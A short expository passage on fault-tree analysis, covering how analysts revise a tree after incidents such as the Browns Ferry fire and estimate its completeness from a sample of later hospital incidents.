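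Analysts should revise the tree whenever something surprises them. After an incident, they can check whether the cause was already in the tree. If it was there with a very low probability, that probability may need to change. If it was missing, they should add it and look for similar causes. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, adding "one event damages all the cables" would also have covered a flood in the same passage, which "a fire damages the cables" would have left out.

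These checks also measure how complete the tree is. If the tree already contained the cause of each of the hospital's next 30 incidents, and those incidents are a fair sample, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the tree covers the causes of at least 90% of such incidents. The count leaves out harm that nobody reports, such as discoloured teeth found years after the child has left the hospital.
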